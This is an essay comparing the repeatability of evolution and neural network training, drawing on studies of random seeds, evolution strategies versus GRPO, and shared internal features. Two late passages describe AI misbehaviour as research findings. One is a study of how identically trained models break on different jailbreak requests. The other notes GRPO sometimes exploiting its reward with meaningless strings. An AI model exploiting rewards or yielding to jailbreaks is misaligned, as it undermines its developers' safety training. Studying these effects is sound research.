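Whitelam and colleagues infer that if two methods produce the same networks, those networks will also generalise alike. The inference is sound, but at a finite *β* their result matches gradient descent only with the average of many runs. Once the runs separate, that average may not resemble any of them. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys and half of the runs settle in each. The average weights then lie between the valleys, where no run ended and the loss may be high.

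Differences in noise can also lead two methods with the same average step to different parts of the same landscape. Mutation at a finite *β* moves the weights indefinitely, while SGD's batch noise disappears wherever the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, then compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a widely used gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Starting from the same model of about 4 billion weights, they used each method to train it on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. When the model was trained on one task at a time, the evolution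 strategy slightly outperformed GRPO on all four.

When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Most of this movement was a random walk through directions that hardly affected the tasks. For such a walk, the expected squared distance is

*α*²*Td*/*N*,

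where *α* is the step size, *T* the number of steps, *d* the number of weights and *N* the number of copies tested per step. With *α* = 0.00075, *T* = 100, *d* = 4 billion and *N* = 30, the distance is about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3.

Directions that hardly matter for one task may matter for another. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy, but had risen to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Side effects on the other training tasks varied widely between random seeds, so the exact differences may not recur. Yet accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two solutions' weights, so the solutions were not in separate valleys of the loss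 landscape.

These two methods at least started from the same model and trained on the same tasks, whereas evolution and network training take place on different landscapes. The proofs cover only small steps on a given landscape. They hold for any smooth landscape, so they don't show where its peaks or valleys lie or how many of them a process could reach.

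## Differences between evolution and training that affect repeatability

Evolution and training differ in where a run starts, where new variants come from, whether the objective changes and how the landscape is shaped. Repeatability depends on all of these, so the two processes may not be equally likely to repeat their results even if they climb a given landscape in the same way.

| Feature of training | Probable effect on repeatability, compared with evolution | Confidence |
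|---|---|---|
| Gradients replace undirected mutation | Higher, for runs from the same start | High |
| Weights start out random | Lower | High for weights, moderate for behaviour |
| One model replaces a population | Could go either way | Low |
| The objective is mostly fixed | Higher, with reinforcement learning a partial exception | Moderate |
| Very many weights, with connected low-loss regions | Higher for loss, unclear for behaviour | Moderate for loss, low for behaviour |
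| SGD sets the weights directly, while evolution selects genomes that build learning brains | Unclear | Low |

These judgements rest on how each process works and on a few experiments. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, writes that no well-developed theory predicts essential differences between the two fields.

### Gradients and undirected mutation

The gradient gives a direction to move every weight, so SGD does not depend on useful variants arising the way a population does.

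To see how this affects repeatability, suppose an organism has two genes, each with two versions, and the four genotypes have these fitnesses: ab 1.00, Ab 1.05, aB 1.03 and AB 1.02. Ab and aB are therefore both peaks.

A population of a million starts at ab, and each of the two mutations occurs in one birth in a billion, or about once in 1,000 generations. The chance that a new mutation takes over is about twice its advantage, or 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A successful A mutation therefore arises about every 10,000 generations and a successful B mutation about every 16,700. Whichever comes first usually decides the outcome, and the chance that it is A is

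0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 62.5 per cent.

The other 37.5 per cent of populations end at aB. Two independent populations would reach the same peak only 53 per cent of the time (0.625² + 0.375²). A population at aB could reach the higher peak only by changing both genes, and either change alone would be harmful.

For gradient ascent, let *x* and *y* be two weights that can take any value from 0 to 1, with fitness

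*f* = 1 + 0.05*x* + 0.03*y* − 0.06*xy*.

This gives the same four fitnesses at the corners of the square, with Ab at (1, 0) and aB at (0, 1). The slope is 0.05 − 0.06*y* for *x* and 0.03 − 0.06*x* for *y*. From (0, 0) both weights rise, but *x* rises faster. Once *x* passes 0.5, the slope for *y* becomes negative, and *y* falls back to 0 after reaching about 0.17. Every run from (0, 0) therefore ends at Ab. A run from (0, 0.6) always ends at aB, because *y* rises high enough to make the slope for *x* negative before *x* has risen far. The dividing line is *y* = *x* + 1/3, and runs that start above it end at aB.

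Gradients remove chance from this example, but the outcome still depends on the starting point. Real training brings back some chance through random batches, which could push a run across the dividing line if it starts nearby. Even so, following a calculated direction instead of waiting for random mutations seems unlikely to make runs from the same start less alike, so this is one of the more certain entries in the table.

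Biased mutation can also make evolution more repeatable. If B mutations were five times as common as A mutations, 75 per cent of populations would end at aB, the lower peak, and two populations would reach the same peak 62.5 per cent of the time. But if B mutations were only 5/3 times as common, half the populations would end at each peak, the least repeatable case. *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* reports that when mutations are in short supply, mutation bias is considerably more likely to make evolution predictable than unpredictable.

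### Random weights and working ancestors

Every population in Lenski's experiment began with a bacterium that could already feed, grow and divide, whereas a network trained from scratch begins with random weights and can do nothing useful. If each run in the two-peak example starts at a random point in the square, 7/9 of runs end at Ab and 2/9 at aB, so two runs end at the same peak about 65 per cent of the time. This is more often than in the evolving populations, but the random start brings back much of the chance that gradients removed.

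Real networks are extremely sensitive to small changes at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier on the same batches in the same order and removed every other source of chance. They changed one copy slightly, then compared the finished networks by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. A rise in loss along this line is called a barrier, and it indicates that the networks settled in different valleys. The two peaks in the example have such a barrier between them, since fitness at the halfway point, (0.5, 0.5), is only 1.025.

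Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier, but the same change had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. After half of the training, a change had to be about 10 per cent as large as the initial weights to produce one. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions, and not the same function with the neurons in a different order, although a better method of matching neurons might find a closer fit.

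Networks that had already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from scratch. Most evolution experiments are more like the pretrained case, because the ancestor already works. But longer pretraining did not always increase stability. On two language tasks, the most heavily trained version of MultiBERT was the least stable of the three that Kwok and colleagues tested.

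Random starts may matter less in very wide networks, where many random contributions tend to average out. A shallow, wide network was the most stable design in the study, but it still had barriers when the change came at the very beginning.

In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) offers another reason why the initial weights could have lasting effects. On this view, the random weights are a pool of variation from which gradient descent selects useful patterns, and training uses up this variation without replacing it, whereas populations keep gaining new mutations. The comparison is only partly right, since gradient descent also changes the patterns it strengthens, and batch noise keeps moving the weights. But it explains why a run that has lost a useful pattern may have trouble getting it back.

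### One model and a population

A population can test many variants at once. In a large enough population starting at ab, both Ab and aB mutants would appear in every generation and compete. If the two types started in equal numbers, Ab would outnumber aB by about 15,000 to 1 after 500 generations. Nearly every large population would therefore reach the higher peak, as gradient ascent from (0, 0) does.

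Evolution isn't always more predictable in a larger population, though. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Szendro and colleagues simulated evolution on an experimentally measured fitness landscape and varied the population size. With a mutation rate of *μ*, evolution became more predictable above a population size proportional to 1/*μ*, where single mutants are in steady supply. It became less predictable again above a size proportional to 1/*μ*², where double mutants become available and can cross fitness valleys to reach new routes and end points. If the mutation rate is one in 100,000, these sizes would be around 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ individuals, ignoring constant factors.

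Large populations don't always end up fitter than smaller ones. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* reports simulations on 50 rugged fitness landscapes. Depending on the landscape, a medium-sized population ended up fitter than a large one in 2 to 54 per cent of runs. A large population tends to take the best immediate step, which may lead to a low fitness peak.

A training run has one model, so no rival lineage can replace it if it settles in a poor region of parameter space. This probably makes training less repeatable than evolution. However, a training run also avoids drift and the accidental loss of useful variants while they are rare, which should make it more repeatable. We do not know which effect is larger. Developers often train several models and keep the best, which adds some competition, but they can afford few full-sized runs.

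Recombination is even harder to match to something in neural network training. It probably helped the fruit-fly populations' genomes converge, but combining two solutions can also produce something worse than either. In the two-peak example, crossing Ab with aB could yield AB or ab. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is averaging the weights of two networks, which works only if there is no large loss barrier between them. Ordinary training does not combine networks, so it has neither this help in converging nor the risk of producing a worse combination.

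### Fixed objectives and changing environments

In nature, the environment changes and competitors evolve. Even in Lenski's flasks, some lineages persisted because they did better when rare. A mutation's fitness then depends on what else has evolved, so early differences between populations can change each population's fitness landscape.

When a network learns from a fixed dataset of text or images, its behaviour does not affect the data. A second run can use the same data and loss, which gives it the same loss landscape. This should make training more repeatable than evolution in the wild, although a fixed landscape can still have several valleys, so runs can end in different ones. Developers often change the objective between stages of training, but they can repeat the whole schedule exactly.

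Reinforcement learning is different because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a model uses some helpful strategy with probability *p*, and the strategy increases its reward by *r*. If a single weight *θ* determines this probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), the slope of expected reward with respect to *θ* is

*rp*(1 − *p*).

The replicator equation contains the same factor, so a rare strategy spreads slowly in both cases. At *p* = 0.001 the slope is about 250 times smaller than at *p* = 0.5.

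The algorithm also has to estimate this slope from actual attempts. If the strategy appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, about 37 per cent of runs won't produce it in their first 1,000. Those runs get no direct evidence that it helps, while luckier runs begin to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can therefore depend on waiting for a rare variant, a wait that gradients otherwise remove. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as mainly amplifying behaviours the starting model already has.

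When several agents learn together, each agent's progress changes the task the others face, much as it does among evolving rivals. The repeatability of reinforcement learning will therefore depend on whether opponents are also learning, as well as on how common useful behaviours are at the start.

### Many weights and connected valleys

Suppose the organism in the two-peak example has a third gene, and that its new version, C, has no effect except to raise the fitness of AB from 1.02 to 1.04. A population stuck at aB can acquire C with no change in fitness, then move through ABC (fitness 1.04) to AbC (fitness 1.05). No step lowers its fitness, so the population can now leave the lower peak.

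Large networks have billions of weights and many possible detours of this kind. Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved paths of low loss connect most or all of the minima that training finds, even where a straight line between them passes through higher loss. This would help explain why separate runs can reach similar losses, since few would get stuck in a minimum with high loss.

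Training runs that reach a similar loss may still behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. A wide, connected region of low loss gives runs more places to stop. The extra dimensions of parameter space could therefore make the loss more repeatable but the mechanism, or the behaviour in new situations, less repeatable.

Evolution may not be very different here, since genomes also have a vast number of neighbours. If every genotype's fitness were an independent random number, a genotype with *n* neighbours would be a peak with probability 1/(*n* + 1). For 20 genes with two versions each, that probability is only 1 in 21, but there are about a million genotypes, so about 50,000 of them would be peaks. Adding dimensions makes each point less likely to be a trap but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of traps. That number depends on how the effects of mutations or weights combine,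 which researchers know for only a few real landscapes.

### Genomes, brains and weights

So far the comparison has matched a genome with a network's weights. CuriousApe11 (2023) questioned this match in a LessWrong forum post, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure and learning rules, whereas in machine learning people choose the network's structure and gradient descent is itself the learning rule. On this view, gradient descent is more like the learning a brain does during its lifetime than like natural selection.

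Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He compares the human genome to the code for training and running an AI system, learning during a lifetime to the training itself, and an adult's thought and behaviour to the trained system. In this comparison, engineers replace evolution as the designers of the learning algorithm. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves rather than leave this to automated search, because the algorithms work by fairly simple principles and take a lot of computation to run.

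Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution takes one small step per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further than its alignment does.) At two updates a second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Most of what it learned is lost when the person dies, apart from what culture passes on. SGD, by contrast, changes the weights directly and keeps the results.

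Pope also argues that modern people are fresh copies of nearly the same learning system as ancestral people, trained on different experiences, rather than ancestral people placed in a new environment. On this view, the two groups are separate training runs with different data. If so, a better guide to repeated training would be how similarly animals with nearly identical genomes turn out when raised in the same or different surroundings.

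The strength of this objection depends on how much of the mind comes from the genome. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes acknowledges a school of thought that gives learning during a lifetime a smaller role, which he associates with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. If they are right, evolution shaped more of the mind directly and resembles SGD more closely. Charlie Steiner points out in another answer that evolution may be the better comparison for future systems that learn how to learn. Language models already do a little of this through in-context learning, an ability they gain in training that lets them pick up a new pattern from their input without any change to their weights.

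Pope's account of evolution is also open to dispute. Other animals imitate their parents and inherit surroundings that earlier generations have altered, so death does not erase everything they have learned. Researchers disagree about why human culture began to develop so quickly. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Pope argues evolution supports no one's position, including his own. The mismatch of levels is not enough to establish that claim. Byrnes himself accepts evolution as an example of general facts about learning, for example, that a system trained with a reward need not come to value that reward.

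The mismatch could make training either more or less repeatable than evolution. Evolution controls what a brain learns only indirectly, so different experiences can produce different adults. But it has also had many generations to remove genomes that build unreliable brains. SGD sets the weights directly, but nothing within a single run favours weights that another run would reproduce. Engineers may provide some of that selection by choosing methods that train reliably. Pope quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes methods that predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

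Most of the laboratory evidence depends little on whether the evolution of human minds is a good model of training. Bacteria and yeast have no brains, and researchers in the protein experiments selected molecules directly for what they could bind. These experiments can still help answer general questions about search, such as when early steps limit later ones.

### Could training have a citrate-like history?

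Potentiating mutations made growth on citrate more likely to evolve in one of Lenski's populations. Something similar could happen in training if there were almost no gradient toward a useful circuit, meaning a group of weights that together perform a task, until its parts existed.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a circuit has *k* parts and its usefulness is the product of their strengths, so it does nothing if any part is missing. The slope for each part is then the product of all the others. If every part starts at the same small strength *ε*, their common strength *u* grows at the rate

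d*u*/d*t* = *u*^(*k* − 1).

The time it takes to reach full strength, *u* = 1, is ln(1/*ε*) for two parts and

(*ε*^(−(*k* − 2)) − 1) / (*k* − 2)

for more than two. With *ε* = 0.01, this is about 4.6 units of time for two parts, 99 for three and 5,000 for four. Doubling the starting strength to 0.02 cuts the wait for four parts to about 1,250, so a run of 3,000 units would complete the circuit from one start and miss it from the other. If every part starts at exactly zero, the circuit never forms.

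Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied a more realistic version. A network receives *d* numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to learn a target that depends on only four of them. If the target is the product *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄, SGD has to find all four together, which takes about *d*³ steps. If the target is

*z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄,

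it can find them one at a time in about *d* steps. For *d* = 100, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is a million steps against 100. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the result for two-layer networks under technical conditions and conjecture that it holds more widely. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) adds that correlations among the inputs can also speed up learning.

Training runs might all assemble a mechanism's parts in the same order even when the parts take a long time to appear, so a long wait does not by itself make the outcome contingent. One example is the induction head, a mechanism that continues a pattern by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the input. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced it to three adjustable numbers in a simplified network. They proved that the total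 wait grows with the square of the input's length, but that the three numbers always emerge in the same order when the weights start at zero.

A closer parallel to the evolution of citrate use would need a component that first develops for some other reason. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) describes one in a two-layer network that learned to label handwritten characters. The network first learned to copy the label of a matching example in its input. It later switched to remembering which label went with each character, though it still relied on that label appearing somewhere in the input. The two strategies shared most of the network's second layer. Copying could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it.

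Timing also mattered, as it did for citrate, because copying could emerge only while the other strategy was incomplete. When the researchers changed the data so that the example in the input exactly matched the queried character, copying no longer faded.

In larger language models, chance can affect whether such parts come together in time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds for each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated string, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and the others learned at widely different times. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models succeeded.

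The ability appeared suddenly, when several attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, acquired the right patterns: one had to look back at the previous item and another had to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the patterns of up to 16 heads into the last saved version that lacked the ability, they recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready and mainly lacked those patterns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, likewise found that the chance of learning some skills rises gradually with network size, even when individual runs clearly succeed or clearly fail.

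Reinforcement learning offers the closest match to a potentiating mutation. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both scored low at first, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Before training, Qwen tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

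Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama worked examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the right habits. Meaningless text of the same length did not help, so longer answers alone did not cause the improvement. The habits made later improvement possible, much as the earlier mutations did in the bacteria. However, the two models differed in design and training data, so the gap between them shows that the outcome depends on the starting model, not how much repeated runs of either model would vary by chance.

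A skill could emerge in training as citrate use did in the long-term E. coli experiment, where the trait depended on earlier chance mutations. This is most likely where a skill needs several parts that each improve the objective little on their own, or where a model has to produce a behaviour by chance before it can be rewarded for it. It should become rarer when models are larger, training is longer or the objective rewards intermediate steps. Researchers could find out when a particular skill became likely by running an analytic replay, which restarts training from saved copies of the network with a new order of data each time.

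## What repeated training runs have in common

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed are a parallel replay experiment, like Lenski's twelve flasks. In a historical difference experiment on language models, researchers can give the same fine-tuning to models with different pretraining, much as Travisano's group moved bacteria with different histories to maltose. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is a shorter second phase of training on a particular task.

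Researchers can also vary the sources of chance one at a time. They can start two runs from the same weights but shuffle the data differently, or start from different weights but keep the data in the same order. Biologists can start two flasks from copies of the same bacterium, but they can't make the same mutations arise in the same order in both.

### Loss and predictions

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled *PolyPythias* to study replays of pretraining. It is a set of 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the loss had jumped suddenly during training.

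The models agreed less about individual answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two models give the same answer to a share *a* of the questions, and chance alone would produce a share *c*, then

*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

On two sets of science questions, *κ* peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If the models use four answer options equally often, *c* is 0.25, so a *κ* of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Two models can therefore score similarly while getting different questions right.

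Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how such differences develop, using five of the ten seeds at each size. They compared the probabilities *p* and *q* that two models gave to each possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the models' probabilities are identical. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

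The models went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, they gave nearly equal probabilities to all words, and the differences between them hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to step 256, they learned how common each word is and became much more alike.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use the preceding words, each in its own way, and diverged sharply.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again. This phase began at about the time induction heads formed.

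Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they started.

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. This is possible because the loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the word that comes next. Two models can both raise that probability from almost nothing to 0.2 but spread the remaining 0.8 over different wrong words. Both then have a lower loss, but they are less alike than when they gave every word the same probability.

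### Different rules from the same data

Networks with similar accuracy can also follow different rules. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this early on with copies of BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of a newly added output layer.

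The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse", which share every word but differ in meaning. Some copies tended to treat the second sentence as following from the first because the words matched, while others took account of the grammar.

Copies that followed the same kind of rule usually had no loss barrier between them, while copies with different rules usually did, so the copies formed clusters in the loss landscape. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters on two other tasks. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers, recalls a possible objection that one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Versions of the models saved during training ruled this out for many runs. Runs near the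 middle of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some near the edge did move to the better cluster.

A larger historical difference experiment found that the effects of chance during pretraining can persist through later training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used models with a billion weights, pretrained on 25 different collections of text with three seeds for each collection. The researchers ran the same safety training twice from each pretrained model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They recorded how often each one refused a large set of harmful requests worded to get round safety training.

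Models from the same pretraining run refused largely the same requests. The correlation between their refusal rates across requests averaged 0.984. It fell to 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds, and to 0.779 for models that had also learned from different text. Chance differences in pretraining gave the models different starting points for safety training, and identical safety training did not erase those differences. In Xie and colleagues' proteins, the effect of the starting point grew steadily with evolutionary distance, but in these models, two runs on the same text differed almost as much as two runs on different texts.

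The choice of text explained about 49 per cent of the variance in the models' overall refusal rates, the pretraining run 32 per cent and the order of the safety examples 19 per cent, though all three estimates are imprecise.

Chang and colleagues also varied initial weights and data order separately. Pairs of models that shared only their initial weights had a correlation of 0.822, as did pairs that shared only their data order. Pairs that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823, so sharing either one alone had no detectable effect.

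They then repeated one run twice with both factors unchanged. The correlation was still only 0.844, because computer chips do not always carry out long calculations identically, and the tiny differences grew during training. In practice, then, a seed does not fully determine the outcome of a large run. Kwok and colleagues similarly found that changing a single weight at the start can send a run into a different valley.

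The results of the two fine-tuning studies seem to conflict over which stage of training matters. In the BERT study, changing the fine-tuning seed was enough to produce different rules, whereas in the other study, changing the order of the safety examples had very little effect on which requests a model refused. One possible reason is that the BERT seeds also gave each copy a new random output layer. Another is that the tasks differed. Chang and colleagues note that other work on BERT found more disagreement from a new fine-tuning seed than from a new pretraining seed, so neither stage is always the more important source of chance variation.

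### The same features inside different networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have often found the same parts in networks trained separately. For instance, many image classifiers develop neurons that respond to edges or curves. Chris Olah, one of these researchers, compared this "universality" to convergent evolution in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021).

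Olah cautioned that the comparison with biology depends on the level of description. The best-known examples of convergence in biology are capabilities, such as flight and echolocation, and networks trained on the same task unsurprisingly acquire the same capability. A shared feature is an internal property, so he thought it more like two organisms evolving the same chemical. A shared circuit, in which the features also connect in the same way, would be more like the same mutation arising twice.

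More recent tests show that some features are more universal than others. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared corresponding layers of image classifiers trained with different seeds. Early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, matched closely, but the match weakened in deeper layers.

The gap widened when the researchers showed the networks altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with false colours. The early layers still matched about as well as before, but the deeper layers matched less well. The deeper layers tended to match better on the sets of altered images that the networks classified more accurately.

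The type of network determined whether individual neurons matched across training runs. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, many neurons had a counterpart in another run. Mixing the activity of one network's neurons into new combinations usually made this one-to-one match worse. Mixing made no difference in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Separate runs of vision transformers represented similar information but spread it across their neurons differently.

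Most of the matching appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues infer that it comes more from shared images and network designs than from the demands of the final task. If so, much feature universality resembles what Powell and Mariscal call Gouldian repetition, in which lineages evolve the same trait because they inherited the same system of development. But networks learn a great deal in one pass through a large image collection, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when during that pass the networks became alike. Their measures may also miss later changes that matter for the task.

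Language models can share a larger pattern of organisation too. Wang, Baker and colleagues (*Embryology of a Language Model*, 2025) trained a model with 3 million weights four times, using a different random seed each time. For each word or word fragment in a sample of text, they measured how strongly the model's prediction depended on each of its 16 attention heads. They plotted the results so that words and fragments with similar patterns of dependence lay close together.

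The plots had much the same shape for all four seeds, with some differences. Beginnings of words, ends of words and repeated phrases each occupied a similar region from seed to seed, and a separate "fin" of spaces and line breaks grew out of the main body during training. All four models shared a design and a source of text, so the result shows how well this structure repeats across seeds, but not whether it would appear with a different design or text.

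### One picture from two kinds of search

Changing the search method can produce much larger internal differences. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained by SGD with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring, some with extra neurons. Users could follow whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

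The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it with SGD to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the same neurons helped draw both sides of the face. Changing one weight could open the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. In the SGD network, symmetry appeared only at the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Two other pictures gave similar results.

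Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder networks "unified" and "factored", because each regularity appears once and separate features have separate controls. They call the SGD networks "fractured" and "entangled". They suspect that fracture and entanglement are also common in large language models, but their evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up a few pens and pencils but failed with the same numbers of ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models.

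Picbreeder differed from SGD in several ways at once, so the comparison does not show that evolution organises networks better than gradient descent. In Picbreeder, people did the selecting, the networks grew from smaller ones, and there was no fixed target. People may also have favoured lineages whose mutations produced interesting new pictures, which would select for an orderly internal structure. Of these differences, Kumar and colleagues most emphasise the lack of a fixed target. They expect that an evolutionary algorithm with one target would often produce the same disorder, and that SGD used in a more open-ended way might produce less of it.

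Two networks that draw the same picture can also respond differently to more training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a picture and then on the original again. They checked whether this damaged the part they had left out of the training.

Their simplest case was the V-shaped function *y* = |*x*|. They built one network by hand so that a single weight, *k*, set the slope of both sides: *y* = *k*|*x*|. If further training on positive values of *x* raises *k* to 1.2 and then returns it to 1, the left side changes with the right and also returns to normal. In a network that learned the function by SGD, many weights affect both sides in unrelated ways, so training can restore the right side without restoring the left.

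The organised networks forgot substantially less, both in this case and with the Picbreeder pictures. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to copy the internal patterns of the organised ones, and this also reduced forgetting. This suggests that the internal organisation was the cause, regardless of the process that produced it. A change could still damage an organised network if it was too large or did not fit the network's organisation.

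### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Language models allow a closer comparison, because two search methods can start from the same weights and optimize the same reward. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers. They ran both an evolution strategy and GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, four times at each of several settings. The standard deviation of the final reward across runs was 0.004 to 0.008 for the evolution strategy and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

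This is the opposite of what we would expect if gradients always made runs more alike. GRPO estimates its gradient from answers in which the model chooses each word partly at random. The evolution strategy instead makes random changes to the weights, then lets each altered copy answer without further randomness. Qiu and colleagues think this gives the evolution strategy a less noisy signal.

Repeated runs of the evolution strategy would probably differ much more in their weights than in their rewards. Hoy and colleagues measured a random walk that covered a distance of about 87 on the first task, so two independent walks from the same start would end about √2 × 87 ≈ 123 apart. GRPO, by contrast, left 88 per cent of the weights almost unchanged.

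The methods also differed in how they earned the reward. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but a larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced them, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when a setting of the weights exploits the reward, nearby settings often score poorly, and that an evolution strategy is less likely to settle there because it scores many altered copies of the model.

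Such comparisons depend heavily on the details of the procedure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the evolution strategy from Qiu and colleagues but a different implementation of GRPO. Both groups trained two of the same models on the number puzzle Countdown, with these results:

| Model | Method | Accuracy in Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy in Abdi and colleagues |
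|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | GRPO | 13.9–14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | GRPO | 13.0–14.5% | 37.6% |

The ranges cover two settings of GRPO. The gap between the two groups' GRPO results is far larger than the gap between methods in most of their other tests. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or how accuracy was measured could explain it. Two groups can therefore report very different outcomes from the same starting weights and nearly the same recipe.

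The groups also disagree about side effects. Qiu and colleagues found that the evolution strategy changed the model's other behaviour less than GRPO did, for a similar reward. Abdi and colleagues found that it caused more forgetting than GRPO. Under the evolution strategy, accuracy on a common-sense test kept falling after puzzle performance had levelled off and ended about 10 per cent below its best, whereas under GRPO it stayed stable. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since a random walk carries the weights further with every step. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on several tasks in turn, 300 steps of the evolution strategy per task clearly damaged earlier skills, but 100 steps did not.

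### Does performance repeat more than mechanism?

In most evolution experiments, performance repeats more closely than the genetic changes behind it. Similarly, separate training runs of a neural network usually reach a similar loss with different weights. The order is less consistent for the network's internal mechanism and its behaviour. Early layers can match closely in networks that treat unfamiliar images differently, so part of the mechanism may repeat more closely than the behaviour. Researchers can't rank the two exactly, because a correlation between neurons and an agreement score for answers are on different scales.

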